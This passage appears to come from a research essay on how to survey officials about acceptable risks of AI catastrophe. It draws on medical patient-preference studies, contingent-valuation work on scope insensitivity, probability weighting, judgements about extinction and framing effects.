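The 8% limit depends on the treatment's benefits and other risks. For patients whose side effects restrict them only a little, going from three to five relapse-free years adds 1.86 to a treatment's value on the researchers' scale. A 5% risk of hospitalisation subtracts 0.10 and a 5% risk of death subtracts 0.94, leaving 0.82. Each further percentage point of death risk subtracts about 0.28, so patients would accept roughly three more points, or 8% in all. If side effects restrict daily life more seriously, the two extra years are worth less to patients and the limit falls to 5%. If there is also a 20% risk of hospitalisation, the limit falls to zero.

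*Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives* reports the risks that 289 participants would accept from a preventive treatment that cut the chance of the disease from 60% to 20%. On average, they would accept a 29% risk of mild side effects, a 9% risk of serious infection and a 0.85% risk of a serious side effect that might be irreversible. All three averages are above the highest risks in the series of choices, which were 10%, 5% and 0.1%, so they are much less certain than they look. The third is especially uncertain, because adjusting for participants' age, education and beliefs changed it to −0.28%, an impossible value, with a standard error of 0.80. The data therefore show little about the gravest of the three harms, which is the one most like a catastrophe, except that people tolerate far less risk of it than of the others.

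In *Different diseases, different needs*, Dutch researchers asked about gene therapy for three inherited disorders with very different prospects. People with type 1 Gaucher disease can expect a nearly normal lifespan on existing drugs. Fabry disease damages the heart, kidneys and nerves, on average more severely in men, and existing drugs help some patients much more than others. Mucopolysaccharidosis III has no approved treatment. It harms children's cognitive development from an early age and shortens their lives, and parents answered on these patients' behalf.

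| Who answered | Number | Chose gene therapy at every risk of mild side effects | Accepted a higher risk of severe side effects than trials suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaucher patients | 15 | 13% | 7% |
| Women with Fabry disease | 45 | 39% | 32% |
| Men with Fabry disease | 17 | 71% | 75% |
| Parents of children with mucopolysaccharidosis III | 8 | 75% | 63% |

The parents started from a higher risk, which makes their 63% more striking. Some trials for their children's disease deliver the therapy directly into the brain, which causes more severe side effects. But the 63% is only five of eight parents, and the researchers found no statistically significant trend across the diseases. The groups were also too small to calculate an average limit for each.

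### What raises or lowers the limit

The larger Chinese survey also suggests that sicker people accept more risk. Yang and colleagues, several of whom work for China's drug regulator, analysed 1,948 answers from patients and caregivers. Those with severe eczema were more willing than those with milder disease to accept rare but grave reactions. If the same holds for officials, those who believe their country is already in serious danger will accept more risk from AI than those content with how things are.

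People also tolerate somewhat more risk when the benefit is larger. When the eczema treatment promised a near-complete recovery, 56% of respondents refused the smallest risk of severe reactions (below 0.1%). When it promised only a partial recovery, 67% refused that risk, and the rest would accept it, at least with reservations. Raising the risk to between 0.1% and 1%, while still promising a near-complete recovery, had about the same effect as reducing the benefit, with 68% refusing.

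People who have already taken a risky treatment seem more willing to take risks. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, works better than the usual first-line drugs but can lead to a brain infection that kills about a fifth of the people who get it. In *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment*, Tur, Tintoré and colleagues (2013) asked 114 patients on natalizumab and 22 on first-line drugs to rate, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (without any doubt), how much they would like to continue with a drug that carried a given yearly risk of a serious side effect. At a risk of 1 in 2,000,000, the natalizumab patients averaged 8.9 and the others 7.5. The averages were 7.5 and 4.8 at 1 in 5,000, and 3.0 and 1.6 at 1 in 50.

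These scores can't be converted into a maximum acceptable risk, because a patient who answers 3 might or might not take the drug. Tur and colleagues also could not tell whether the groups differed because being on natalizumab had made patients more accepting of risk or because more accepting patients had chosen it. The same problem would arise if officials who had worked with advanced AI for years tolerated more risk than their colleagues. To find out why, researchers would need to question the same people before and after they started that work.

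The effect of experience also varies. *Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer*, a Canadian study, found that participants who had experienced severe short-term side effects cared less about avoiding them, perhaps because they knew they could cope. It also cites a 2020 survey in which breast cancer patients who had received more than six lines of therapy gave serious side effects more weight than patients who had received only one.

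The actual and perceived severity of an illness can also affect risk acceptance differently. In the natalizumab study, neither patients' level of disability nor their recent relapses predicted how much risk they would accept, but believing their illness was severe came close to doing so. In the arthritis study, however, participants who thought they were likely to develop the disease accepted about 7 percentage points less risk of mild side effects than the rest, the opposite of what one would expect. They gave that opinion after imagining a 60% chance of the disease, so the exercise may have influenced it.

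The evidence on education is mixed. Myeloma patients with a college degree were more likely to accept risk in exchange for benefit, but neither education nor skill with numbers made a detectable difference among the relatives of arthritis patients. Two-thirds of those relatives were graduates, so the study may have included too few people without degrees to detect a difference. Sutphin and colleagues suggest that myeloma patients with less education may have simplified a difficult task by looking only at the risk of death. If so, the difference has little to do with what patients value. Age had a more consistent effect. Older myeloma patients were less willing to trade risk for benefit, and relatives over 60 accepted about 4 percentage points less risk of serious infection than younger ones.

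### People who refuse every trade

The 8% limit in the myeloma study applies only to the 65% of respondents who traded risks against benefits. Sutphin and colleagues identified this group using a statistical method that sorts respondents by the pattern of their choices. Another 28% chose solely by the risk of death. The remaining 7% chose in ways that looked random, so their preferences could not be inferred. If the second group's limit is zero, the average across the first two groups is about 5.6%. The typical respondent in the first group would comfortably accept a treatment with that risk, but everyone in the second would reject it.

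The size of the refusing group partly depends on how researchers analyse the data. In an earlier two-group version of the model, 53% of patients seemed to care only about the risk of death. Yet just ten of the 176 chose the treatment with the lower risk of death in all eight questions. The 28% is therefore an estimate of how many people were probably following a rule, and some of them may have done so to save effort.

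Answers about gene therapy were even more sharply divided. Within most of the disease groups, many respondents always chose gene therapy and many always refused it. Relatively few were in between, where an average limit would have fallen. Larger studies of haemophilia patients in Belgium and the United States had found similar divisions, so it is less likely that the Dutch pattern arose by chance in a small sample. But people with strong opinions about gene therapy may have been especially keen to take part.

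Some people who refused every offer seem to have been willing to accept some risk. Twelve of the Gaucher patients refused gene therapy at every risk of mild side effects in the survey, but when the researchers asked for the lowest risk they would tolerate, apparently only five said they would accept none. The eczema survey had no such follow-up question. Its lowest category was "below 0.1%", which includes one in a billion, but many respondents may have read it as close to 0.1%.

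A survey of officials should therefore ask those who refuse every risk why they refuse, and report how many there are before giving any average for the rest. An official who rejects any chance of human extinction on principle needs a different reply from one who would accept a one-in-a-million chance.

### Regulators and clinicians compared with patients

The studies described so far surveyed the people who would take the treatment, or their parents and caregivers. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, ran a pilot study that also put the same questions to regulators. *Incorporating patient preferences into drug development and regulatory decision making* (2016) reports that 98 regulators, 29 patients or carers and 12 healthcare professionals completed a short online questionnaire about outcomes in advanced cancer. The agency then checked the answers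 with them in face-to-face meetings. According to EURORDIS's *Patients in Benefit Risk at EMA* (2018), participants first gave their preferences in a given scenario and then said how much they would trade.

In *Who truly represents the patient perspective?*, Crompton describes a pilot study in which participants said how large an increase in the probability of toxic side effects they would accept for each additional 1% chance of surviving for 12 months. Regulators and healthcare professionals were more cautious than patients, carers and patient advocates taken together. Among participants concerned with melanoma, a skin cancer, patients would accept more risk than carers and much more than advocates, who were more cautious than even the regulators. Crompton doesn't give the sizes of these differences. The melanoma results need confirmation because the whole pilot included only 29 patients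 and carers.

Doctors seem to differ from patients in the same direction. Tur and colleagues cite an earlier study in which patients on natalizumab would accept a higher risk of the brain infection than their physicians would. Research from China, cited in the Canadian cancer study, found that people with lung cancer cared less about overall survival than their relatives or oncologists did. People who care less about survival might more readily accept a risk of death to feel better, although the researchers in China didn't put the question in those terms.

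The EMA pilot can't establish that people are more careful with other people's lives. Regulators differ from patients with advanced cancer in two ways, since they are deciding for others and most of them presumably don't have advanced cancer themselves. Patients with little time left may accept a toxic drug because they have less to lose. Regulators may also be thinking about their jobs, because approving a harmful drug would probably bring them more blame than rejecting a useful one.

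### How an agency uses the numbers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the clearest example of a regulator using measured risk tolerance in a decision. *Incorporating patient-preference evidence into regulatory decision making* (Ho, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2015) reports a discrete choice experiment, conducted for the FDA's medical device centre, with 540 American adults with obesity. The results were used to build a tool for FDA staff. They can enter a device's risks to find the smallest weight loss for which patients would accept them, which is a willingness to accept, or enter the weight loss to find the maximum acceptable risk of death. For example, to accept a device with a 0.01% risk of death, a risk-tolerant patient would want to lose about 10% of their body weight and keep it off for five years.

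The agency soon had a borderline case, the Maestro system, a pacemaker-like implant that helps people control hunger. PreScouter's *FDA approved device to treat obesity* (2015) describes a trial in which 157 patients received a working implant and 76 an inactive one. After a year, the first group had lost 8.5% more excess weight than the second, short of the 10% goal. (Excess weight is only part of body weight, so this goal can't be compared with the 10% in the survey example.) The FDA still approved the device. The trade publication Drug Discovery and Development reports that the agency considered the trial, an advisory panel's recommendations and its own survey, which showed that a group of patients would accept the implant's risks for the expected weight loss.

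The survey was probably not decisive by itself. Another reason for the approval, according to the magazine Managed Care, is that patients with the inactive implant regained a significant amount of weight in the months after the trial. Fewer than 4% of those with a working implant had had a severe reaction to the therapy or a problem with the device. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, published by RTI, which worked on the survey, acknowledges that nobody can say how much weight the agency gave the survey. The FDA also required the manufacturer to follow at least 100 patients for five years, so it could still find out if the approval was a mistake.

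Agencies have since used preference studies sparingly. *Integrating the Voice of the Patient Into the Medical Device Regulatory Process* counted only five completed FDA device decisions that had included them, and attributes this partly to uncertainty about how to design a suitable study. Houyez, in *Patient preferences studies*, describes a European example in which patients weighed hair regrowth from ritlecitinib, a drug for severe hair loss, against three-year risks of serious infection, cancer and blood clots. They valued regrowth so highly that the assessment found that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks from the patient's perspective.

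The FDA's current guidance on patient preferences about medical devices dates from 30 March 2026. According to the notice for *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026), it replaces guidance from 2016 and binds neither the agency nor the public. Manufacturers may submit preference studies but don't have to. Gebben, an economist at the agency, notes that the old guidance dealt mainly with the decision to allow a device onto the market, whereas the new one also covers earlier and later stages. For instance, patients can help choose which outcomes a trial should measure, and after approval they can say how they regard risks that remain uncertain.

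In the same month, the agency published guidance on weight-loss devices. The guidance contains thresholds for effectiveness, a grading system for adverse events and matrices for evaluating devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices*. Manufacturers can therefore find out what the agency expects before they design a trial. They could not learn this from a survey result unless someone turned it into a rule.

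Drug regulators are still working on common principles for preference studies. ICH's *General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2025) is a draft guideline from an international council that harmonises drug regulation, and the FDA issued it for comment in February 2026. In a presentation on the draft, Pignatti of the EMA stresses that preference studies are not mandatory and do not replace data on whether a drug works and is safe. Janssens reported on interviews with 143 people involved in medical products, and one concern among the regulators was that companies or others might misuse preference studies to overrule the usual criteria for efficacy and safety. An AI developer could similarly cite a survey of risk-tolerant officials in place of evidence that its system is safe.

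### Accepting a risk on behalf of others

The FDA could approve Maestro for people willing to take its risks because everyone else could decline the implant. A regulator could do the same with a myeloma treatment that killed 5% of patients, since those who refused any added risk of death could take maintenance drugs instead. A government that deploys an AI system with some chance of causing a global catastrophe also imposes that risk on people who would refuse it, so it needs a single limit for everyone. A survey can't determine whether that should be the average, the median or the limit of the most cautious tenth, because that is a question of fairness. Medicine mostly avoids this question by asking each patient for consent.

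Medical risks are also easier to check than the risk of an AI catastrophe. If 10,000 people took a treatment with an 8% risk of death, about 800 would die. If the true risk were twice as high, doctors would notice within the first few hundred patients and could stop. An AI system with an 8% chance of causing one global catastrophe would most likely cause none, and that outcome would reveal very little about whether the true chance was 8% or 16%. Patients in these surveys could take the stated risks as given, and clinical trials can often check such figures. Officials would compare their limit with an estimate that nobody can check in this way, which may be a good reason to set the limit lower than they would for a known risk.

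A patient who accepts an 8% risk of death is also risking only their own life, and in the myeloma study the danger passed within three months. The patient receives the whole benefit, whereas officials who approve an AI system might gain little from it personally, and some of the people who could die would gain nothing.

Health research offers only weak evidence on how people's tolerance for risk changes when somebody else bears it. Most of the Dutch parents in the gene therapy study were willing to take large risks for their children. In the Chinese eczema survey, where caregivers answered for most of the under-18s, the answers for children were more cautious than those for adults. The melanoma carers in the EMA pilot were more cautious than the patients. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Dutch parents faced a devastating disease with no approved treatment, while the Chinese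 caregivers were dealing with a chronic skin condition. But they don't provide a factor for converting a patient's own limit into a limit for other people.

The myeloma patients were formally choosing for someone else as well. Many had been treated before CAR-T was available, so Sutphin and colleagues asked them to advise an imaginary friend of the same sex, about the same age and with a similar outlook on life, intending this as a stand-in for the patient's own decision. If people treat a friend's risk differently from their own, the 8% already reflects a mixture of their attitudes to both.

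Drug regulators have not settled who may answer on behalf of people who can't answer themselves. The draft international guideline, ICH E22, excludes caregivers' preferences. In EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E22 guideline*, a network of leukaemia patients' advocates objects that this leaves no way to include very young children or people with advanced dementia. A survey about AI catastrophes would have the same problem on a much larger scale, because those at risk include children and people who aren't yet born.

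A public-health official who approves a vaccination programme for millions of strangers would be a better model for AI policy than a parent or carer, who decides for one person they know well, but few studies seem to measure such officials' risk tolerance. The 98 regulators in the EMA pilot are the closest match among the studies described here, but they were answering about drugs for people with advanced cancer, who could refuse the treatment.

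Researchers could measure part of the difference directly when they survey officials about AI. They could ask each official for the highest risk of death they would accept from a treatment for a serious illness, first for themselves, then on behalf of a friend, and then when approving it for a whole population that could not opt out. If the illness and the benefit per person stayed the same, any difference between the answers would reflect who bears the risk and who has a choice. If an official would accept 5% for themselves but only 0.1% for the population, it would be misleading to use the 5% figure in policy.

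## Very small probabilities and very large harms

Most of the patients in these health studies weighed risks between about 0.1% and 10%, and the worst possible outcome was their own death. In a study of AI risk, an official might have to judge a 0.001% risk that 10 million people die. Few people have an intuitive sense of numbers like these, and their answers often barely change when researchers make the harm or the probability many times larger, a pattern called scope insensitivity. As a result, an official might give the same limit for two disasters, one a hundred times worse than the other, without believing that they are equally bad.

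### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known demonstration followed the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989. Exxon expected officials to price the damage by contingent valuation, so it hired researchers to examine the method, which uses surveys to ask people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues asked people at two shopping malls how much they would pay to cover waste-oil ponds where migrating waterfowl die. Covering the ponds would save 2,000 birds in one version of the questionnaire, 20,000 in another and 200,000 in the third. Respondents said they would pay an average of $80, $78 and $88, respectively. The median was $25 in all three groups.

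Respondents in the first group were therefore offering 4 cents a bird, and those in the third were offering less than a twentieth of a cent. Desvousges and colleagues calculate that the differences might have been statistically significant with samples at least twice as large. Even then, people would have been paying about $8 more to save 198,000 more birds.

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that a story about birds in danger brings a single image to mind, perhaps an exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil. People's feelings about that image determine how much they offer to pay to save the birds, and the number of birds hardly matters. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* explains donations in a similar way, arguing that emotion is either triggered or not and doesn't grow with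 the number of lives at risk.

People are also insensitive to quantity when they value other goods. Kahneman and colleagues cite a survey in which residents of four western American states would pay only 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one. British respondents would pay 29% more for a road safety programme that prevented three times as many non-fatal injuries. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people would pay only four times as much when the risk was about 600 times as large. An official who reads about an engineered pandemic may likewise picture one overcrowded hospital, whether the question is about 10 million deaths or a billion.

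People do take the size of a harm into account when they notice it and can tell whether it is large, for instance after seeing harms of several sizes. But Kahneman and colleagues find that people then add size to their judgement as one more bad feature, when they ought to multiply by it. Adding isn't enough for a break-even probability, because if every death counts equally, the loss *L* has to double when the number of deaths doubles.

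Economists who use contingent valuation have often blamed such results on poor surveys. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economist Richard Carson counts more than 30 tests for scope insensitivity that used separate groups of respondents. Critics of the method had claimed that hardly anyone besides Exxon's researchers and Kahneman had run such a test. The argument has gone on for decades. Whitehead (2024) defends the field's usual practices against Desvousges and two co-authors in a dispute over whether payments for the parts of a good add up to the payment for the whole.

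Some of the disagreement is about what counts as passing. A lenient test requires only that people pay more for a larger benefit, while a strict one requires that the payment rise by enough. In 1999 the economists James Hammitt and John Graham reviewed 14 studies that reported how payments varied with the size of a reduction in a health risk. Payments rose detectably with the size of the reduction in 11 of them, which supports the economists' side of the disagreement, but the increase was always much less than proportional, which supports the psychologists' side. The strict test matters more for a survey of risk tolerance, because a limit that falls by a third when it should fall to a hundredth of its original value is still badly wrong.

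### Making small risks visible

It is hard to say how much more people should pay to save more birds, since someone might care about the survival of a species but not about each duck. Payments for personal safety are easier to judge. If someone would pay up to $500 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they should be willing to pay nearly $1,000 to cut it by 2 in 10,000, because the larger cut is twice as likely to save their life and neither sum makes them much poorer. Hammitt calculates that, on standard assumptions, a person who earns $40,000 should pay at least 1.95 times as much for the larger cut.

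The amount people say they would pay to reduce a small risk rises far less than in proportion to the reduction. In a British survey that Hammitt and Graham reviewed, respondents considered a foreign bus trip with an 8 in 100,000 risk of death. On average, they would pay £137 to cut that risk by 4 in 100,000 and £155 to cut it by 7 in 100,000, and 42% of them gave the same figure for both.

Perhaps respondents couldn't picture the difference between the risks. Hammitt and Graham tried comparing risks with minutes in a year, so that 20 in 100,000 became 105 minutes, but this made people no more sensitive to the size of the risk. Pictures seem to work better. Loomis and duVair showed some respondents a pie chart and others a risk ladder, on which each higher rung stands for a greater risk, and payments did rise with the size of the risk reduction. *Valuing Health for Environmental Policy with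 Special Emphasis on Children's Health Issues*, workshop proceedings edited by Hsu (1999), describes their experiment.

Corso, Hammitt and Graham (2001) compared three visual aids. They posted materials to people across the United States, then telephoned to ask what they would pay for an air bag that cut their yearly risk of dying in a car crash by either 5 or 10 in 100,000. One group had a ladder with a linear scale, and another had one with a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples of risk. Both ladders showed familiar hazards for comparison, such as the 2 in 10 million chance of being killed by lightning. A third group had a sheet with 25,000 dots, and the fourth had no visual aid.

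Payments rose with the risk reduction in every group except the one without an aid. Only the groups shown the dots or the logarithmic ladder gave answers consistent with proportionality. The table compares median payments from an earlier analysis of the same interviews with some of the results above. It puts them on one scale by listing an elasticity, which is the logarithm of the payment ratio divided by the logarithm of the size ratio. The elasticity is 1 if answers are proportional and 0 if they don't change.

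| What people valued | Size multiplied by | Payment multiplied by | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds saved | 100 | 1.10 | 0.02 |
| Road injuries prevented | 3 | 1.29 | 0.23 |
| Risk from chlorinated water | about 600 | 4.0 | 0.22 |
| Crash risk, no visual aid | 2 | 1.10 | 0.14 |
| Crash risk, linear ladder | 2 | 1.37 | 0.45 |
| Crash risk, logarithmic ladder | 2 | 1.65 | 0.72 |
| Crash risk, 25,000 dots | 2 | 1.93 | 0.95 |

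Dots haven't fixed the problem in every study. In other researchers' survey about surviving a cardiac arrest outside hospital, people who saw a dot array would pay less for the larger improvement than for the smaller one. Dots are also impractical for the smallest risks. One dot in 25,000 represents 0.004%, so showing the 0.0005% limit derived earlier from the blackout example would take 200,000 dots, or eight sheets. A logarithmic ladder can show risks from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion on a single page, so it is the better choice for AI.

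### How much a small probability counts

Even someone who understands a small risk perfectly well may give it too much weight, as prospect theory predicts. People overweight certainties too, according to Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*. In 1992 the two psychologists proposed a formula for the weight that a probability *p* receives:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^*γ* / (*p*^*γ* + (1 − *p*)^*γ*)^(1/*γ*).

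When *γ* is 1, the weight equals the probability, and lower values of *γ* mean more distortion. They estimated *γ* at 0.69 for losses. For a probability of 0.1%, the numerator is 0.001^0.69, or 0.0085, and the denominator is 1.011. The weight is about 0.0084, so a 0.1% risk counts as if it were about 0.8%.

This can greatly change a stated limit. The cautious official described earlier regards the catastrophe as 999 times as bad as the benefit is good, so his break-even probability is 0.1%. If he follows the formula and gives the benefit the remaining weight, he will stop when the *weight* of the catastrophe reaches 0.1%, which happens at a probability of about 0.0045%. His stated limit is then about 22 times stricter than his values imply, and an analyst unaware of the weighting would conclude that he thinks the catastrophe is about 22,000 times as bad as the benefit is good.

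The formula also helps explain why zero risk is so appealing. Reducing a risk from 0.1% to zero lowers its weight by 0.84 percentage points, while reducing it from 1.1% to 1% lowers its weight by only 0.26, even though the probability falls by the same amount in both cases.

Correcting an official's answer with this formula would be rash, though, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to gambles for modest sums, with no probability below 1%. At much smaller probabilities, people may do the opposite and ignore the risk. An official who hears "one in a million" and stops worrying might accept that risk for a harm of any size.

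A badly chosen answer scale can distort the results even if respondents weigh probabilities perfectly. Imagine ten officials, of whom two would accept no risk, two would accept 0.01%, three 0.1%, one 1% and two 5%. Their median limit is 0.1%. If the lowest option on the scale is 1%, seven of the ten can't give their real answer. If those seven tick 1%, the median becomes 1%, and if they leave the question blank, the median of the remaining three is 5%. Adding a 0% option doesn't solve the problem, because the five officials with small but positive limits may round down and look as if they reject all risk. A better scale would fall by factors of ten to one in a billion, followed by "less than that, but not zero" and then "no risk at all".

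### Checking one limit against another

Researchers can test whether an official grasps the size of a harm by asking for a second limit, keeping the benefit the same but changing the number of deaths. If an official would accept at most a 1% risk of one million deaths, the break-even formula implies that she regards those deaths as 99 times as bad as the benefit is good. If she values every death equally, 100 million deaths are 9,900 times as bad as the benefit is good, and her break-even probability falls to 1/9,901, or about 0.01%, which keeps expected deaths at about 10,000.

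If she says 1% again, she is accepting a million expected deaths for a benefit she had just judged to be worth 10,000. Taken literally, her answer means each death in the larger catastrophe matters only a hundredth as much as a death in the smaller one. If she says 0.1%, she is treating the larger catastrophe as about ten times as bad, although it kills a hundred times as many people. Her elasticity is then about 0.5, close to that of the respondents who saw the linear ladder.

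Psychologists have found that people do judge this way. *Compassion Fade* contrasts the principle that every life has equal value with experiments in which people valued saving a life less when the tragedy around it was larger. Few officials would defend valuing lives this way once they saw it written down as a principle, so a flat answer is probably a mistake in most cases.

Still, a flat answer, with the same limit for both disasters, could be a considered view. An official might believe that either disaster would destroy the state she is responsible for, and that her duty to that state outweighs everything else. Others could reasonably set a lower limit for the larger disaster than proportionality implies. A hundred million deaths might bring down the food supply, hospitals and trade that the survivors depend on, and then 0.001% would be a more sensible limit than 0.01%. To find out whether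 officials hold such views, researchers can show them what their two answers imply, let them revise either one, and record both the original and the revised figures. An official who keeps a flat answer and can explain why is probably expressing a value.

An experiment with 1,000 Americans suggests that comparisons of this kind change people's answers, though they may change little else. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked how likely extinction this century would have to be for its prevention to become society's very highest priority. Some participants first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Their median for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% among those who answered the extinction question first. These figures are not risk tolerances, because nobody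 is accepting the risk in return for a benefit.

Extinction would kill roughly 8,000 times as many people as the loss of that city, so halving the figure is a small correction. Participants could have been anchored by the number they had just given for the city, so the lower figure may not be a correction at all. It also had no detectable effect on how they would divide resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare and education. Officials could similarly revise their stated limits when prompted and then approve the same systems as before.

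### Extinction and near-extinction

So far we have measured harm in deaths, but many people who worry about AI think human extinction would be far worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested whether the public agrees, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two.

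In the basic version, only 23% of the British participants who gave the expected ranking chose the second difference. Schubert and colleagues also ran versions that changed the victims, the harm or the information about the future, and repeated the experiment in the United States.

| Version | Britain: second difference greater | United States: second difference greater |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
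| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

Almost all of these increases over the basic version were statistically significant, except for sterility in the American sample. Oxford students answered much like the public, with figures of 37% in the basic version and 77% when the future was very good. The researchers also recruited people whose main cause was reducing the risk of extinction or similarly permanent disasters. Of the 28 of these people who answered the basic version and gave the expected ranking, 24 chose the second difference.

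The majority weren't ignoring numbers, since the first difference in the basic version is the death of 80% of humanity and the second is the death of the remaining 20%. Anyone who only counts deaths should therefore choose the first difference and consider extinction 1.25 times as bad as the 80% catastrophe. An official who reasons this way and accepts a 0.01% risk of the 80% catastrophe should accept about a 0.008% risk of extinction. An official who chooses the second difference judges extinction more than twice as bad as the 80% catastrophe, so the limit should be below 0.005%, and possibly far below it if future generations count for a great deal.

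Schubert and colleagues think that participants partly neglected the long-term consequences, since a short reminder roughly doubled the share who chose the second difference. That seems plausible, although a reminder may also hint at the answer the researchers want. By contrast, telling participants that the future would be very good gives them new information about what extinction would destroy, and it is rational to respond to that. Two officials with the same values could therefore set different limits on extinction risk because only one of them expects a very good future.

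A survey question about "the death of most or all of humanity" would combine these two harms. Researchers should ask respondents for a separate limit on each, and what kind of future they had in mind.

### When the answer is "no risk is acceptable"

Some officials will refuse to name any positive number. Their limit may really be zero, they may object to the question, or they may be unwilling to trade lives for the particular benefit on offer.

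By the break-even formula, a sincere limit of zero means that no finite benefit could make up for the catastrophe. This is a demanding position, because refusing a system can also be dangerous. If the networks that control a country's nuclear weapons already carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and an AI system would reduce it to 0.01%, an official who wants the smallest total risk should deploy the system. An official who still refuses may believe that it is wrong to create a new danger even to remove a larger one. That moral view is coherent, but recording it as a very strong aversion to deaths would be a mistake.

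Protesters give zero for reasons unrelated to their risk tolerance. They may think that nobody can know the probability, distrust the developer, or believe that officials have no right to make such a choice. Contingent valuation researchers have long dealt with such responses. In the bird survey, Desvousges and colleagues classed 95 of the 1,205 responses as protests and excluded them, but kept 146 other zeros as genuine. Zeros made up 17% of the answers they analysed, and would have made up 25% if they had kept the protests. They point out that most surveys with only yes-or-no questions don't ask for reasons, so protesters go unnoticed. Threshold series and choice experiments about AI could easily have the same fault.

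The psychologist Philip Tetlock has studied the third kind of refusal. Many people hold some values sacred, meaning they think it wrong to trade them for ordinary goods such as money. Tetlock calls such an exchange a taboo trade-off. In an experiment published in 2000, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a dying boy and spending the money on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy. When the choice was between the lives of two boys, they thought better of an administrator who took his time. An official may likewise feel it is shameful even to consider how many deaths economic growth is worth, yet be willing to weigh lives against lives.

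Follow-up questions can separate these groups. The interviewer could first reduce the risk to one in a billion. Officials who accept that have a limit above zero that was too small for the original scale to record. The interviewer could then replace the economic or military benefit with lives saved, for instance by a system that prevents pandemics. Those who now accept some risk were probably refusing a taboo trade-off, and their answer of zero applies only to the first benefit. The interviewer could next stipulate that independent evaluators have confirmed the risk and that parliament has authorised the decision. Those who then change their minds were most likely protesting. The interviewer can reasonably treat the rest as sincere after asking them to explain their reasons in their own words.

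This procedure can fail, because a tired or embarrassed official may eventually agree to something just to end the interview. An official may also object to the question and still hold a sincere limit of zero. Researchers should therefore publish the number of officials in each group and show how the results change when doubtful cases change groups. A few doubtful cases could decide the outcome. If a government based its limit on the most cautious tenth of 50 officials, five sincere zeros would rule out any system with a known risk of catastrophe. But if an analyst reclassified all five as protests and excluded them, the same rule might allow some of those systems.

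## How wording changes the answer

An official's answer can change when the same choice is described differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. This complicates turning a stated tolerance into policy, because the same official may set a much stricter limit under one description than under another.

### The disease problem

In the best-known framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same two programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved: 400 people would die under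 one, while the other offered a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

The effect has replicated well, though it is smaller than it first looked. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment with 6,271 people in 36 samples. The effect was statistically significant in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and never in the opposite one. The effect size (Cohen's *d*) was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. That is a gap of a little under 30 percentage points between the two wordings, compared with 50 among the original students. The effect did not differ detectably between the United States and other countries, or between online and laboratory samples.

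Some critics have suspected that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200, which would give them a good reason to prefer the certain programme. The psychologist David Mandel argued that the effect largely disappears once the wording is precise. Joe and Leif (2013) tested this with a replication, reported in *Exactly* on the blog Data Colada, and found that the effect persisted when the wording included "exactly".

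A more worrying exception comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) gave 1,000 Americans a version about relaxing restrictions in their own state in the autumn of 2020. The gap between the two wordings was only about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant. The details don't support the idea that wording stops swaying people when a choice is real to them. Respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID showed a larger gap than the rest, about 20 points, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Most other pandemic replications also found effects at least as large as those of Klein and colleagues. Gaines's "saved" wording repeated the figure of 600, which may have helped narrow the gap by making it easier to see that the two options had the same expected number of deaths.

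### Gains, losses and the reference point

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which is whatever they treat as normal. If 200 of 600 people survive, that is a gain of 200 lives when the reference point is that all 600 people die, and a loss of 400 when it is that nobody dies.

The wording matters because each additional life makes less of an impression than the one before, whether lives are counted as saved or lost. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, with a minus sign for losses. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth 14.1. Saving 600 is worth 24.5, so a 1/3 chance of saving them is worth 8.2, and the certain programme seems better. When the same outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths feel like −20 and a 2/3 chance of 600 deaths feels like −16.3,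 so the gamble seems less bad.

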